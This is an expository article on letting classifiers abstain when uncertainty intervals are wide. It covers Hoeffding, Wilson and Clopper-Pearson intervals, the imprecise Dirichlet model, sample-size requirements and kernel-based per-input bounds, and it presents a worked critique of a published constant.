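# Abstaining from classification when uncertainty intervals are wide

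## Probabilities, uncertainty intervals and the option to abstain

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or patient records, into a fixed list of classes. Classification with abstention, also called classification with a reject option, lets the program return no label. Researchers have studied the idea since at least 1970, and it has attracted new interest as classifiers have moved into fields such as medicine and engineering, where a wrong label can do serious harm. One reason to withhold a label is a shortage of examples. A classifier that has learned from very few will normally still label every input, whether or not the data support the label. The width of an uncertainty interval, a range of values around an estimated probability, shows this shortage, and a rule can withhold the label until more data have narrowed the interval.

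### What one probability leaves out

Many classifiers are probabilistic, meaning that they give each class a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a photograph of a road sign, the output might be 0.7 for "stop", 0.2 for "give way" and 0.1 for "no entry". Software that needs a single label normally takes the class with the highest number. The 0.7 is an estimate that seven in ten signs that look like this one are stop signs, and it can be badly off. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of two photographs that a neural network misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

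A predicted probability also doesn't show how many examples the model was fitted on. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) fitted the same type of model twice to estimate the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, once on 40,830 patients and once on a random 500 of them, of whom 35 had died. For one patient, the small model estimated the risk at 0.24. They then refitted it on 10,000 resampled versions of its data (bootstrapping) to see how much the estimate would vary. The resulting 95% interval ran from about 0.08 to 0.58, from quite a low risk to a very high one, which a doctor shown only the 0.24 would not know.

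Estimating a probability precisely takes many examples. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) describes a robot-learning system that runs an experiment whenever its classifier is too uncertain. Training on 10,000 images of handwritten digits still left wide intervals around many of the classifier's outputs, and the paper uses a coin to explain why. Suppose you toss a coin once and it lands tails. A fair coin does that half the time, and a coin with a 0.9 probability of tails does it nine times in ten, so the toss favours the biased coin by a factor of only 1.8, which is very weak evidence. A cautious observer might discard only the coins for which the observed result had a chance below 5%. After one tails, she can discard only coins that land tails less than 5% of the time, so her range for the probability of tails is 0.05 to 1.

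A class label carries as little information as a single coin toss. The classifier has to learn a probability, say 0.7, from training examples that are labelled only "stop" or some other sign. Baumann and Schön contrast this with regression, which predicts a continuous quantity, so a single measurement can already be informative. A thermometer reading, for example, gives the temperature up to the error of the instrument. In classification, the labels of other inputs help only as far as one may assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities.

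### Intervals, validity and the failure probability

An uncertainty interval is a range around an estimated probability, meant to contain the true probability. Write p for the true probability of a class at some input, p̂ for the classifier's estimate and ε for the margin of error. Baumann and Schön look for a margin such that

|p − p̂| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The failure probability δ is the allowed chance that the interval misses the true value. A common choice is 0.05, which gives a 95% interval. The margin depends on the input, δ and the number of examples. For the same data, a smaller δ gives a wider interval.

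An interval is valid if it contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level. The cautious observer's rule is valid at δ = 0.05. If the coin's true probability of tails lies between 0.05 and 0.95, neither result of the toss leads her to discard that value. If the true probability is 0.03, she discards that value only when the coin lands tails, which happens 3% of the time. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since the interval from 0 to 1 contains every probability, but nobody can act on that interval.

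Statisticians build such intervals in two main ways. A frequentist confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a stated share of many repeated samples. This guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any single interval. A Bayesian credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each value was before the data came in.

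People often read a confidence level as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports this mistake even among experienced, well-educated people. A related mistake, assuming that a narrow interval means precise data, matters more for abstention based on width. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, warn that a valid interval can be narrow when the data are poor. In their example, a rescue crew looks for the hatch in the middle of a 10-metre submersible, guided only by two air bubbles that may each have risen from any point along the hull. Bubbles half a metre apart leave 9.5 metres of possible positions for the hatch, while bubbles 9.5 metres apart leave only half a metre. Yet one valid 50%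 procedure, the best of those considered by the usual frequentist standard, returns an interval half a metre wide in both cases. A rule that abstains when intervals are wide therefore needs intervals that widen as the evidence weakens, which validity alone does not guarantee.

### Two coins with the same estimate

Suppose that someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got heads half the time, and that nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which came from an unknown mint. A reasonable person would say that the probability of heads is 0.5 for both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that if every possible bias is equally plausible, standard Bayesian averaging also gives a probability of 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called knowing that chances are equal and not knowing the chances "two quite different states of knowledge". Intervals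 distinguish these states, since a 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.51 for the first coin and from 0 to 1 for the untossed one.

The remaining uncertainty about the well-studied coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. More examples of the same kind do not remove it, so the next toss would be just as hard to predict after another 10,000. The untossed coin also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little data and which more data can reduce. If the observer began by treating every bias as equally plausible, a single tails lowers her estimated probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, while the same result barely changes her estimate for the well-studied coin. After a few hundred tosses she may find that the new coin lands heads nine times in ten, and her predictions improve. If she finds instead that it is fair, only the aleatoric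 uncertainty is left, and more tosses will not improve her predictions.

When a classifier withholds a label because the interval is wide, more labelled examples are worth collecting. When the interval is narrow and centred near 0.5, they are not, and the case needs a different kind of information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap on a single feature but separate once a second is added, though the richer model needs more data to fit. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe a situation that fits neither case neatly. A classifier that can draw only straight boundaries will keep making mistakes where the true boundary curves, however many examples it receives.

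The distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (randomness) and epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) is useful but not absolute. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss. Someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in flight could predict the result better than chance, so what had looked like pure randomness would turn out to be missing knowledge. The distinction therefore depends on the model's inputs. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that machine-learning researchers have used each term for several different mathematical quantities, including variances, densities and measures of information, and treated them as one thing.

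More data do not always reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two types of input. Labels for the common type are fair coin flips, while labels for the rare type all depend on a hidden switch with two equally likely positions. A classifier trained only on the common type learns nothing about the switch, however long it trains, but one labelled example of the rare type reveals the switch's position. In the paper's noisy version, a small share of the ordinary training data is of the rare type, and n examples help very little unless that share is at least around 1/n. The example is artificial, but its practical lesson seems sound, namely that extra data must bear on the input in question. An experiment that follows an abstention can provide such data by labelling the very input that the classifier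 could not settle.

### One input or the average over all of them

The interval for a classifier's average accuracy and the interval for one patient's probability of a diagnosis have similar names, and confusing them can be dangerous. Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right. The 95% interval for its average accuracy over the whole mix of cases is very narrow, from about 94.6% to 95.4%. But the next patient may have a combination of symptoms that appeared twice in the training data, and the interval around her probability of a given diagnosis could cover most of the range from 0 to 1. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case, not on average. Riley and colleagues note that estimates are more uncertain for people whose characteristics were rare in the data behind the model, which an average over everyone hides.

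When researchers check a finished model on new patients, they can group people by predicted risk and compare the predictions with what happened. In one breast-cancer example from Riley and colleagues, people with an estimated five-year recurrence risk of 0.8 had an actual risk between 0.78 and 1.00. That interval is more specific than average accuracy, but it still applies to everyone with the same score, whatever their age or history.

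Deciding whether to abstain on an input requires an uncertainty interval for that input. Baumann and Schön found that most existing error bounds for classifiers hold only for the risk averaged over all inputs. Such a bound can help decide whether to trust all of a classifier's answers or none of them. A bound for the particular input lets the classifier answer in regions where it has seen many examples and abstain elsewhere, so it can be useful long before it is reliable everywhere.

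### Abstention and how to score it

Abstention means that the classifier returns no label and passes the case on. Much of the literature calls this rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues write it as a function that returns either a class or the symbol ∅ for "no prediction". The fallback, meaning what happens next to a withheld case, may be a human decision, a safe default action such as stopping a machine, or an experiment, as when Baumann and Schön move a pendulum to find out which weight hangs on it.

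Two numbers describe the performance of a classifier that can abstain. Coverage is the share of cases that it answers. (Statisticians also use "coverage" for how often an interval contains the true value, defined above as validity.) Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that it answers. If a classifier answers 80 of 100 cases and gets 4 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Dividing by all 100 cases would understate the error rate as 4%, because it would count the 20 withheld cases as successes.

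Selective risk and coverage are not very informative on their own. A classifier that answers only the one case out of 100 it is most confident about can reach a selective risk of zero, but its coverage is 1% and someone else has to handle the other 99 cases. A classifier that abstains at random lowers its coverage without changing its selective risk on average.

The safety argument for abstaining requires that a wrong label be worse than the fallback, and that the withheld cases be the ones the classifier would probably have got wrong. In the example, suppose that the classifier, if forced to answer, would have mislabelled 10 of the 20 withheld cases, and that the fallback makes no errors. Abstaining then avoids 10 wrong labels but uses the fallback 20 times, which is worthwhile if a wrong label is more than twice as bad as a fallback. If the withheld cases were no harder than the rest, the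 classifier would have mislabelled only about one of them, and a wrong label would have to be more than 20 times as bad. Chow's rule, from 1970, turns this comparison into a threshold on the probability. How bad each outcome is depends on the situation, not on the classifier. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated prostate-cancer risk of 0.005 and an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. If he were 85 with several other illnesses, he might reasonably decide against a biopsy, but if he were 40 and healthy, he might look at the upper end of the same interval and ask for more tests.

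## How intervals from counted examples narrow with sample size

The simplest probabilistic classifier counts labels among identical inputs. Suppose a clinic asks every patient three yes-or-no questions, about fever, cough and recent contact with a sick person, and later learns from a lab test who had flu. To classify a new patient, the program looks up the n past patients who gave the same three answers, counts the k who had flu, and returns p̂ = k/n as the probability of flu. If 7 of 10 had it, p̂ is 0.7. As long as the patients are independent and come from the same population as the new one, p̂ differs from the true probability p only because of the random error in a small sample, and fairly simple formulas bound that error.

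### A margin that depends only on the number of examples

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For labels coded as 1 (flu) and 0 (no flu), it reads

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof first bounds the chance that p̂ exceeds p by at least ε. For any positive number λ, this happens exactly when exp(λn(p̂ − p)) is at least exp(λnε). A non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a positive value a with a chance of at most m/a (Markov's inequality), so it is enough to bound the mean of exp(λn(p̂ − p)). Because the labels are independent, this mean is a product of n factors, one per label, each at most exp(λ²/8) whatever p is. The chance of an overestimate this large is therefore at most exp(n(λ²/8 − λε)). The choice λ = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nε²). The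 same bound holds for underestimates, and adding the two gives the factor of 2 in front.

Setting the right-hand side equal to the failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

At δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.43 for 10 examples, 0.14 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000. If 7 of 10 examples are flu cases, the interval runs from 0.27 to 1. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. A half-width of 0.05 requires 738 examples, and 0.01 requires 18,445.

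An interval's width is much less sensitive to the failure probability δ than to the sample size, because it depends on δ only through a logarithm. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide, and roughly doubling the number of examples restores the original width. This helps a classifier that issues many intervals. If each of 1,000 intervals has a 0.05 probability of missing the true value, about 50 of them could be wrong. Setting each failure probability to 0.05/1,000 keeps the chance of any miss to at most 5% and makes the intervals only 1.7 times as wide.

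The same correction applies when someone rechecks one interval after each of 1,000 new examples and stops as soon as it excludes a value such as 0.5, because each check is another chance of a false result. Someone who waits until Hoeffding's margin has shrunk to a set size doesn't need the correction, because that margin depends only on n and the stopping point is therefore known from the start.

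### Narrower intervals from the same counts

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the labels split evenly or nearly all agree. But the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so an interval that takes this into account can be narrower. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared interval methods on results from medical-imaging models and found that Hoeffding's intervals were typically more than three times as wide as standard ones. They measured this on scores for how well a model had outlined an organ or tumour, and such scores vary less than yes-or-no labels do. For counted labels, the difference is smaller when p is in the middle of its range. Hoeffding's interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the one from the usual large-sample formula at p = 0.5, 1.5 times at 0.7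 and 3.2 times at 0.95.

The large-sample formula in most textbooks, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) at the 95% level. It is a poor basis for abstention because it can be very narrow even with almost no data. If three patients out of three had flu, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1, so a rule that abstains when intervals are wide would answer with complete confidence. Adding examples does not reliably fix the problem. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true probability is 0.005, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 examples but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 examples, the interval for a count of one positive label becomes just too short to reach 0.005.

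Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this collapse by using the spread that each candidate value of p would itself produce. It keeps every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving this quadratic inequality gives

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²).

Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that, because z² is close to 4, the interval's centre is the proportion after adding about four imaginary examples, half of them positive. These examples shift the centre a lot when n is 3 and hardly at all when n is 1,000. Three flu cases out of three now give an interval from 0.44 to 1.

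The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a large-sample approximation. A 95% interval excludes every proportion p that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed count k, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low.

| Flu cases | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.27–1.00 | 0.35–0.93 | 0.40–0.89 |
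| 70 of 100 | 0.56–0.84 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.60–0.78 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.67–0.73 |

Clopper–Pearson intervals are valid for every n and p, but Brown and colleagues call them "wastefully conservative" because they usually contain the true value more often than required. For up to 40 examples, they recommend Wilson's interval or a very similar Bayesian one. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and for the number of extra examples needed to offset it. In the three cases in the table, the extra width over Wilson's interval is about 0.09, 0.01 and 0.001, or roughly 1/n, so it is substantial with ten examples but negligible with a thousand.

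The choice between the two methods depends on what happens when an interval misses the true value. Wilson's interval is only approximately valid. Brown and colleagues calculated that for probabilities very close to 0 or 1, a 95% interval may contain the true value only about 84% of the time. When a class is nearly certain, though, the intervals that miss end too low, so a cautious classifier would abstain too often, which is the less dangerous mistake. Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 and considers both methods reasonable. Resampling, which Riley and colleagues used for their heart-attack model, did worse in very small samples. With ten test cases, André and colleagues found that the typical 95% Wilson interval for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the simplest bootstrap interval.

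### An interval that narrows as 1/n

Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, published in 1996, starts from a problem with Bayesian estimates. When k of n examples have a label, a common type of prior acts like s extra imaginary examples, a share t of which have that label, so the estimate becomes (k + st)/(n + s). Someone with no prior knowledge has no good way to choose t. Suppose she adds one imaginary example per class. If the classes are "flu" and "not flu", 7 flu cases among 10 patients give an estimate of 8/12, or 0.67. If the clinic instead divides "not flu" into nine other diagnoses, the same patients give 8/20, or 0.40.

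Walley instead used every value of t at once. Hutter (2009) shows in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that the estimate then ranges from k/(n + s), if all s imaginary examples carry other labels, to (k + s)/(n + s), if they all carry this label. The interval has width s/(n + s), which no longer depends on the number of classes. Before any data arrive, it runs from 0 to 1. Walley suggested setting s between 1 and 2.

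For s = 2, the model's interval is 0.58–0.75 for 7 of 10, 0.686–0.706 for 70 of 100, and 0.699–0.701 for 700 of 1,000. Ten times the data makes this interval about ten times narrower, but a Hoeffding interval only about three times narrower. The two intervals measure different things. Each value in the model's interval is the best estimate under one prior, and the width shows how much these estimates differ. They differ only because of the s imaginary examples, whose share of the total, s/(n + s), shrinks roughly as 1/n.

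This calculation leaves out sampling error. Another thousand patients from the same population might easily include 680 flu cases, or 720, and either count would shift the interval by ten times its width. If the true probability p is 0.7, the interval for s = 2 contains it in about 50% of samples of 10, 17% of samples of 100 and 5.5% of samples of 1,000. With more data, the interval becomes less likely to contain p, even though both of its ends move towards p. An abstention rule that treated the interval's width as the whole uncertainty would start answering far too early.

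Hutter accounts for both sources of error by computing a credible interval under each prior and taking a range that covers them all. The posterior spread shrinks as 1/√n and the dependence on the prior as 1/n, so sampling error dominates once there are more than a few examples. For s = 1 and 95% credible intervals that leave out 2.5% at each end, the combined range is exactly the Clopper–Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues give the ends of that interval as quantiles of two beta distributions, which are the posteriors under the two most extreme priors in Walley's model. This explains why the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 1/n wider than Wilson's, and the excess can be read as an allowance for not knowing the prior.

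The choice of s remains a judgement. If none of 18 similar patients had flu, s = 2 puts the upper end at 2/20, or 0.10, while the Clopper–Pearson interval still reaches 0.19. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with several components failing from one cause, concludes that s = 2 makes the model learn too fast from zero counts and argues for a range of values of s when prior information is available. Alharbi, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2021), in *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees*, note other criticisms of the model and prefer an alternative that also gives lower and upper probabilities. Even so, the model's interval is easy to compute and useful for the narrower purpose of showing whether an estimate still depends on arbitrary prior assumptions. Credal classifiers, which work with a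 set of probability distributions, build on the model.

### Only examples near the input count

In all these formulas, n is the number of past patients with the same answers as the new one, not the size of the data set. With three yes-or-no questions there are eight combinations of answers, so 10,000 patients provide an average of 1,250 for each. With ten questions there are 1,024 combinations and about ten patients for each, so Hoeffding's margin is 0.43. With twenty questions there are more than a million combinations, and at least 99% of them have no patients. A margin of 0.05 for every combination of ten answers would take about 756,000 patients even if they were spread evenly. Real patients are concentrated in the common combinations, so rare ones have very few.

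Measurements such as temperature or blood pressure make the problem worse, since hardly any two patients match on all of them. The usual remedy is to pool inputs that are similar but not identical. A classification tree, the type of classifier that Alharbi and colleagues study, groups examples by their answers to only the most informative questions, then counts the labels in each group. Kernel methods weight each example by its similarity to the input. Pooling raises n and narrows the interval, but the interval then applies to the average over the pooled patients. If the new patient differs from that average, the interval can be narrow and still wrong for her.

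An interval for a rare class can be too wide to guide a decision even when there are many similar inputs. Suppose that one of 100 similar patients had a rare disease. Wilson's interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.054, which is narrow on a scale from 0 to 1 but covers a thirtyfold range of risk. A doctor might ignore a risk of 0.2% and investigate one of 5%. Measuring how well a classifier finds a rare class also takes many examples, because only members of that class count towards the sample. Anglin considers a text classifier that is expected to find 90% of the positive texts. Estimating that share with a 90% interval and a margin of 0.05 takes 99 positive texts, which requires 396 texts in total if a quarter are positive, or 9,900 if only 1% are.

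Finally, examples add less information if they are not independent. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, used about 2,550 light-scattering spectra of single cells from a handful of blood donors and cell-culture batches. When they treated every spectrum as independent, their classifier correctly identified 91%, 75% and 89% of the cells in three tumour lines. When they tested it on batches left out of training, the figures fell to 31%, 38% and 30%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. An interval based on the number of spectra would have been very narrow but misleading about new batches.

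Anglin gives a correction for samples in which each person contributes several texts. If each person contributes B texts, and ρ is the share of the variation in the classifier's success that comes from differences between people, n texts count as about n/(1 + ρ(B − 1)) independent ones. For 100 people with 30 texts each and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 texts count as about 770. More texts from the same people would raise that number only slowly, and never above 1,000.

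### When the interval narrows onto one half

More data cannot settle the label if exactly half of all patients with a given set of answers have flu. The 95% Wilson interval narrows from 0.24–0.76 for 5 cases out of 10 to 0.47–0.53 for 500 out of 1,000, but the label "flu" would still be wrong for half of these patients.

Probabilities close to one half are nearly as difficult. Hoeffding's margin is smaller than the distance between p and 0.5 only when n exceeds ln(2/δ)/(2(p − 0.5)²). At δ = 0.05, this takes 47 examples if p is 0.7, 738 if p is 0.55 and 18,445 if p is 0.51. Those 18,445 examples would establish that flu is the more probable label, but that label would still be wrong 49% of the time. A rule based only on the interval's width would stop abstaining at this point, so an abstention rule must also depend on where the interval lies.

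### How many cases it takes to measure accuracy

The same formulas apply to a classifier's average accuracy, with k as the number of test cases it gets right. Beleites and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises 90 of 100 white blood cells. The 95% interval, here a Bayesian one, runs from 0.83 to 0.94, which for that task means anything from quite bad to quite good. Narrowing it to a width of 0.1 would take 141 test cells, or 153 if the classifier recognised 89% of them instead of 90%. The classifier needed only about 20 training cells of each type to reach 90%, so testing it this precisely would take about seven times as many cells of that type as training it did.

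A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence. After six correct answers out of six, the interval extends down to 0.65, and its lower end reaches 0.95 only after 58 correct answers in a row. Beleites and colleagues recommend at least 75 test cases for a classifier that works well, counting independent cases, such as patients, rather than measurements.

André and colleagues obtained similar figures from a much larger comparison. They used 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ or a tumour. For each model and task, they fitted a distribution to the real results, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and recorded how wide the intervals were and how often they contained the true performance. Narrowing the interval to a total width of 0.1 typically took about 250 test cases in classification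 and about 50 in segmentation. They think this is probably because a classified image yields one bit of information, right or wrong, while a segmented image yields roughly one per pixel.

The 250 and the earlier 141 are consistent, since the large-sample formula gives 138 cases for an accuracy of 0.9 and 246 for an accuracy of 0.8, because results vary more as accuracy falls towards one half. The measurements also fit the square-root rule, with balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each class) taking about 1,000 cases to reach a width of 0.05. These are typical values, and some data sets did considerably worse. With 50 test cases and the simplest bootstrap method, all the severe failures for plain accuracy occurred in data sets where some classes were much rarer than others.

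All these sample sizes are for estimating one average over the whole mix of cases. If the clinic used 250 test patients to measure the accuracy of its ten-question classifier, at least 774 of the 1,024 combinations of answers would not appear in the test.

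## Intervals for a single input from kernel classifiers

Kernel classifiers weight each training example by its similarity to the new input, so they can classify photographs of road signs even though two photographs almost never match exactly. Baumann and Schön derived an uncertainty interval for one such classifier. The interval's width depends on where the new input lies relative to the training examples, so it can be narrow for a common type of sign and wide for a rare one.

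### Estimating a probability from similar examples

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Baumann and Schön use the Gaussian kernel, which in its simplest form is

k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity falls off. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, inputs one length scale apart 0.61, and inputs three length scales apart 0.01. For images, r is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels.

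The classifier estimates the probability of each class separately, by kernel ridge regression. For the class "stop", it codes each training label cᵢ as 1 if the sign is a stop sign and 0 if it is not. It then finds the function f that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (cᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖².

The sum measures how badly f fits the labels, the norm ‖f‖ measures how rough f is, and λ sets how heavily roughness counts. The solution has a closed form,

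p̂(x) = cᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹k(x),

where c is the list of zeros and ones, K is the n × n table of similarities between training examples, k(x) is the list of their similarities to the new input, and I is the identity matrix. In effect, p̂(x) is a weighted sum of the labels. The inverse matrix corrects for redundancy, so that twenty nearly identical photographs don't get twenty times the influence of one. Some weights can be negative, and p̂(x) can therefore fall slightly below 0 or rise above 1, which a final rescaling prevents.

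### The two parts of the margin

The estimate p̂(x) can be wrong because few examples lie near x and because the examples have labels instead of probabilities. To separate these errors, Baumann and Schön imagine a classifier that receives the true probability p at each training input instead of the label. If this classifier's estimate is p̄(x), the total error is at most |p(x) − p̄(x)| + |p̄(x) − p̂(x)|.

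The bound on the first error uses the power function,

ϱ(x) = √( k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹k(x) ).

Far from all the examples, the entries of k(x) are close to zero and ϱ(x) is close to 1. At an input with training examples of its own, ϱ(x) is close to zero. To see why this is the right quantity, imagine a function that is zero at every training input. The classifier would then estimate zero everywhere, whatever the function did in between. With λ = 0, ϱ(x) is exactly the largest value that such a function can reach at x if its norm is at most 1. Baumann and Schön assume that the true probability function satisfies ‖p‖² ≤ Γ for a known number Γ, and they obtain

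|p(x) − p̄(x)| ≤ √Γ · ϱ(x).

The second error comes from the randomness of the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̄(x) − p̂(x)| ≤ σ · ϱ(x)/√(nλ) · √( ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ ),

where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and nλ. The number σ describes how widely a label scatters around its probability, and the paper sets it to 1/4. The determinant grows with the number of clearly different inputs in the training data. The proof bounds the combined noise of all the labels by a quantity that does not involve x, so for a given class the bound applies to all inputs at once. Someone who classifies 1,000 images therefore does not have to divide δ by 1,000, as with separate Hoeffding intervals.

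### A check with all examples at one point

The formula is easiest to check when all n examples lie exactly at x, a case that the paper does not work out. Every entry of K is then 1. The estimate is the share of positive labels divided by 1 + λ, and the margin simplifies to

√(Γλ/(1 + λ)) + σ √( (ln(n + 1) − 2 ln δ) / (n(1 + λ)) )

as long as nλ is at most 1. Baumann and Schön use λ = 0.0001 and Γ = 2 throughout. The first term is then 0.014 for every n, so with a fixed λ the interval never becomes narrower than that on each side. With δ = 0.05 and σ = 1/4, ten examples give a half-width of 0.24.

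This interval is too narrow. Ten tosses of a fair coin give at most two heads or at least eight 10.9% of the time, and the interval then always misses the true value of 0.5. It should miss at most 5% of the time.

The error is in σ. By the standard definition, a mean-zero random quantity ω is σ-sub-Gaussian if the mean of exp(sω) is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every number s. For a fair-coin label, ω is +1/2 or −1/2, and the mean of exp(sω) is about 1 + s²/8 when s is small. The upper bound is about 1 + s²σ²/2, so σ² must be at least 1/4 and σ at least 1/2. The paper appears to have used the correct bound for σ² as a bound for σ. The table gives the half-widths for both values of σ and the share of fair-coin samples that the printed interval misses.

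| Examples at x | Half-width, σ = 1/4 (printed) | Fair-coin samples missed | Half-width, σ = 1/2 | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 10.9% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.7% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.7% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The printed interval fails when there are few examples, which is when the interval matters most for abstention. With a thousand examples, the constant 0.014 and the slowly growing logarithm compensate for the mistake. With σ = 1/2, the interval is valid for the fair coin at all three sample sizes. It is somewhat wider than Hoeffding's interval, partly because it must hold at every input.

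*Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (Murali, Rojas and Baumann, 2026) repeats the mistaken value of 1/4, although the standard definition in its appendix rules that value out. The description of the published code, Baumann's *Frequentist bounds for multi-class classification*, cites the 2024 paper for the method and mentions no correction.

The interval widens quickly away from the data. Suppose 1,000 examples all lie at one point, a tenth of a length scale from x. With σ = 1/2, the smoothness term rises from 0.014 to 0.14 and the label term from 0.06 to 0.57, which makes the interval useless. The labels are no noisier than before, and p̂(x) is still practically the share of positives among the same 1,000 examples. The label term is ten times larger only because the proof multiplies the noise by ϱ(x)/√(nλ), which is a very loose bound when λ is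 small. Examples on all sides of x would keep ϱ(x) smaller, but real images rarely have close neighbours on all sides, which may be partly why the intervals stay wide even with thousands of images.

### When the training labels may be wrong

In the robot system of Baumann and Schön, each training label comes from an experiment that identifies the weight on a pendulum, and the experiment can be wrong. Write q for the highest allowed chance of this. The full margin has two further terms, a second noise term and

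(1 − q) · **1**ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹k(x).

The product after (1 − q) is a sum of the classifier's weights. In the worked case, the sum over all examples is very close to 1. If the experiments are wrong 5% of the time, this term alone adds 0.95 to the margin, and the lower end of the interval cannot rise above about 0.05. The same limit applies if the sum includes only examples of the class in question. The formula would also widen the interval as the experiments became more reliable.

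Baumann and Schön nevertheless report a simulation in which the program accepted a label whenever the lower end of the interval exceeded 0.8, and it accepted enough labels to save experiments. The program can hardly have used the printed factor. The error seems to come from the proof, which subtracts 1 − q from the mismatch between the true and the identified label, even though 1 − q is the chance that they agree. The average mismatch is at most q, so the factor should almost certainly be q, which adds only 0.05.

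The second noise term has the same problem as the first. The paper sets its σ to (1 − 2q)/(2 ln((1 − q)/q)), or 0.153 for q = 0.05, but this is a formula for σ², so σ should be about 0.39. The paper's value is too small because σ² can never be less than the variance, and 0.153² is 0.023, while an error that occurs 5% of the time has a variance of 0.0475. With all these corrections, 100 examples at x give a half-width of 0.35 when 5% of experiments are wrong, about twice the 0.18 for correct labels.

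### How smooth the true probability has to be

Labels at the training inputs say nothing about other inputs unless the true probability changes gradually. In this method, the assumed limit on that change is Γ. The functions that a kernel can represent are sums of bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, zᵢ), together with limits of such sums, and the squared norm of a sum is ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A steep slope needs large bumps of opposite sign close together, and these make the norm large. The assumption ‖p‖² ≤ Γ implies

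|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ √Γ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

With Γ = 2, a probability can rise from 0 to 1 over about three quarters of a length scale but not over a shorter distance.

If Γ is too low, the interval can be narrow and wrong. Suppose that every example lies a tenth of a length scale from x and that 90% of them are positive. With Γ = 2, the formula allows the probability at x to differ from the probability at the examples by at most 0.14. If the true probability at x is 0.2, more examples at the same place will narrow the interval around the wrong value, and the classifier will answer with increasing confidence. If Γ is too high, the classifier abstains more often than it needs to, which takes more time but is safer.

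Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, show the same failure in a program that searches for the best setting of a controller and may test only settings it has classified as safe. The program stays within the safe region when it uses the true norm, but if the norm is too small, the intervals stop containing the true function and the program eventually tests an unsafe setting. They call the assumption of a known bound "highly unrealistic", since nobody can determine the norm of an unknown function from the problem itself.

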